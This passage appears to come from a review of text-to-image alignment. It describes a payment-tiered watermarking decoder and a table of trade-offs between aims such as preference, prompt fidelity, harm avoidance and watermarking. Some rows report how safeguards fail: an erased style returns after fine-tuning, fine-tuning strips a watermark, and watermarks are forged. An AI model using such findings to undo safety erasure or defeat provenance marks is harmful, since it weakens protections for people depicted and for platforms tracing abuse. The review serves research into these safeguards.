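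The paper reports reliable recovery of the message, including after common edits and the tested changes to the model. It also reports that subscribers' pictures stay close to the original decoder's output and that the three access levels look clearly different. Detection requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to match.

This system gives subscribers sharp pictures and trial users blurred ones, whether or not the request is harmful, so a subscriber who asks for an abusive picture can get a sharp one. The watermark could help the company trace that picture to the customer, but it also puts an identifier in every harmless picture the customer makes. A developer could presumably train the decoder to black out pictures from unsafe requests instead, but would still need a reliable way to recognise such requests.

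### The pairs compared

In the table, "conflicts" means that pursuing one aim worsened a result for the other. A method might still improve both.

| Pair | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference and prompt fidelity | Helps and conflicts | Models that match captions better tend to score higher on preference, but Hong and colleagues found that training on a preference score weakened the match |
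| Human preference and variety | Conflicts | Training on PickScore cut a diversity measure from 0.70 to 0.54 in tests by Tan and colleagues |
| Prompt fidelity and factual correctness | Helps | Stating the facts in the prompt raised the share of fully correct pictures from 27.1% to 40.8%, according to Yu and colleagues |
| Subject fidelity and prompt fidelity | Usually conflicts within one method | Training too long on a few photographs makes a model ignore the rest of the prompt |
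| Harm avoidance and prompt fidelity | Conflicts, but partly avoidable | Yousaf and colleagues measured a loss of 4.7 points on TIFA with DES and 0.9 with SAGE |
| Harm avoidance and factual correctness | Conflicts in some cases | OpenAI's expert judged a few pictures about dangerous substances accurate enough that they might help a novice |
| Demographic balance and factual correctness | Conflicts if one rule covers every prompt | Google's Gemini drew historically wrong German soldiers in 2024 |
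| Personalisation and concept erasure | Conflicts | Abdalla and colleagues saw an erased style return by step 100, or after about step 600 with GIFT |
| Personalisation and marks in the denoising network | Conflicts, but depends on the mark | Wang and colleagues lost AquaLoRA's message in fewer than 100 steps but could still read SleeperMark's after 1,600 |
| Robustness and resistance to forgery in watermarks | Conflicts | Correct bits in StegaStamp forgeries of everyday scenes rose from 65.4% to 99.0% in tests by Zhang and colleagues |
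| Protection against different kinds of harm | Helps and conflicts | In tests by Xiang and colleagues, steering away from hate reduced harmful output on violent prompts but increased it on sexual ones |
| Watermarking and picture quality | Little conflict | FID was 24.31 without a mark and 24.42 to 24.63 with the older marks tested in *ALIEN* |
| Watermarking and variety | No good evidence | Gowal and colleagues consider a loss of variety very hard to test for |
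| Watermarking and harm avoidance | No good evidence | The system by Shi and colleagues bases access on payment, not harm |
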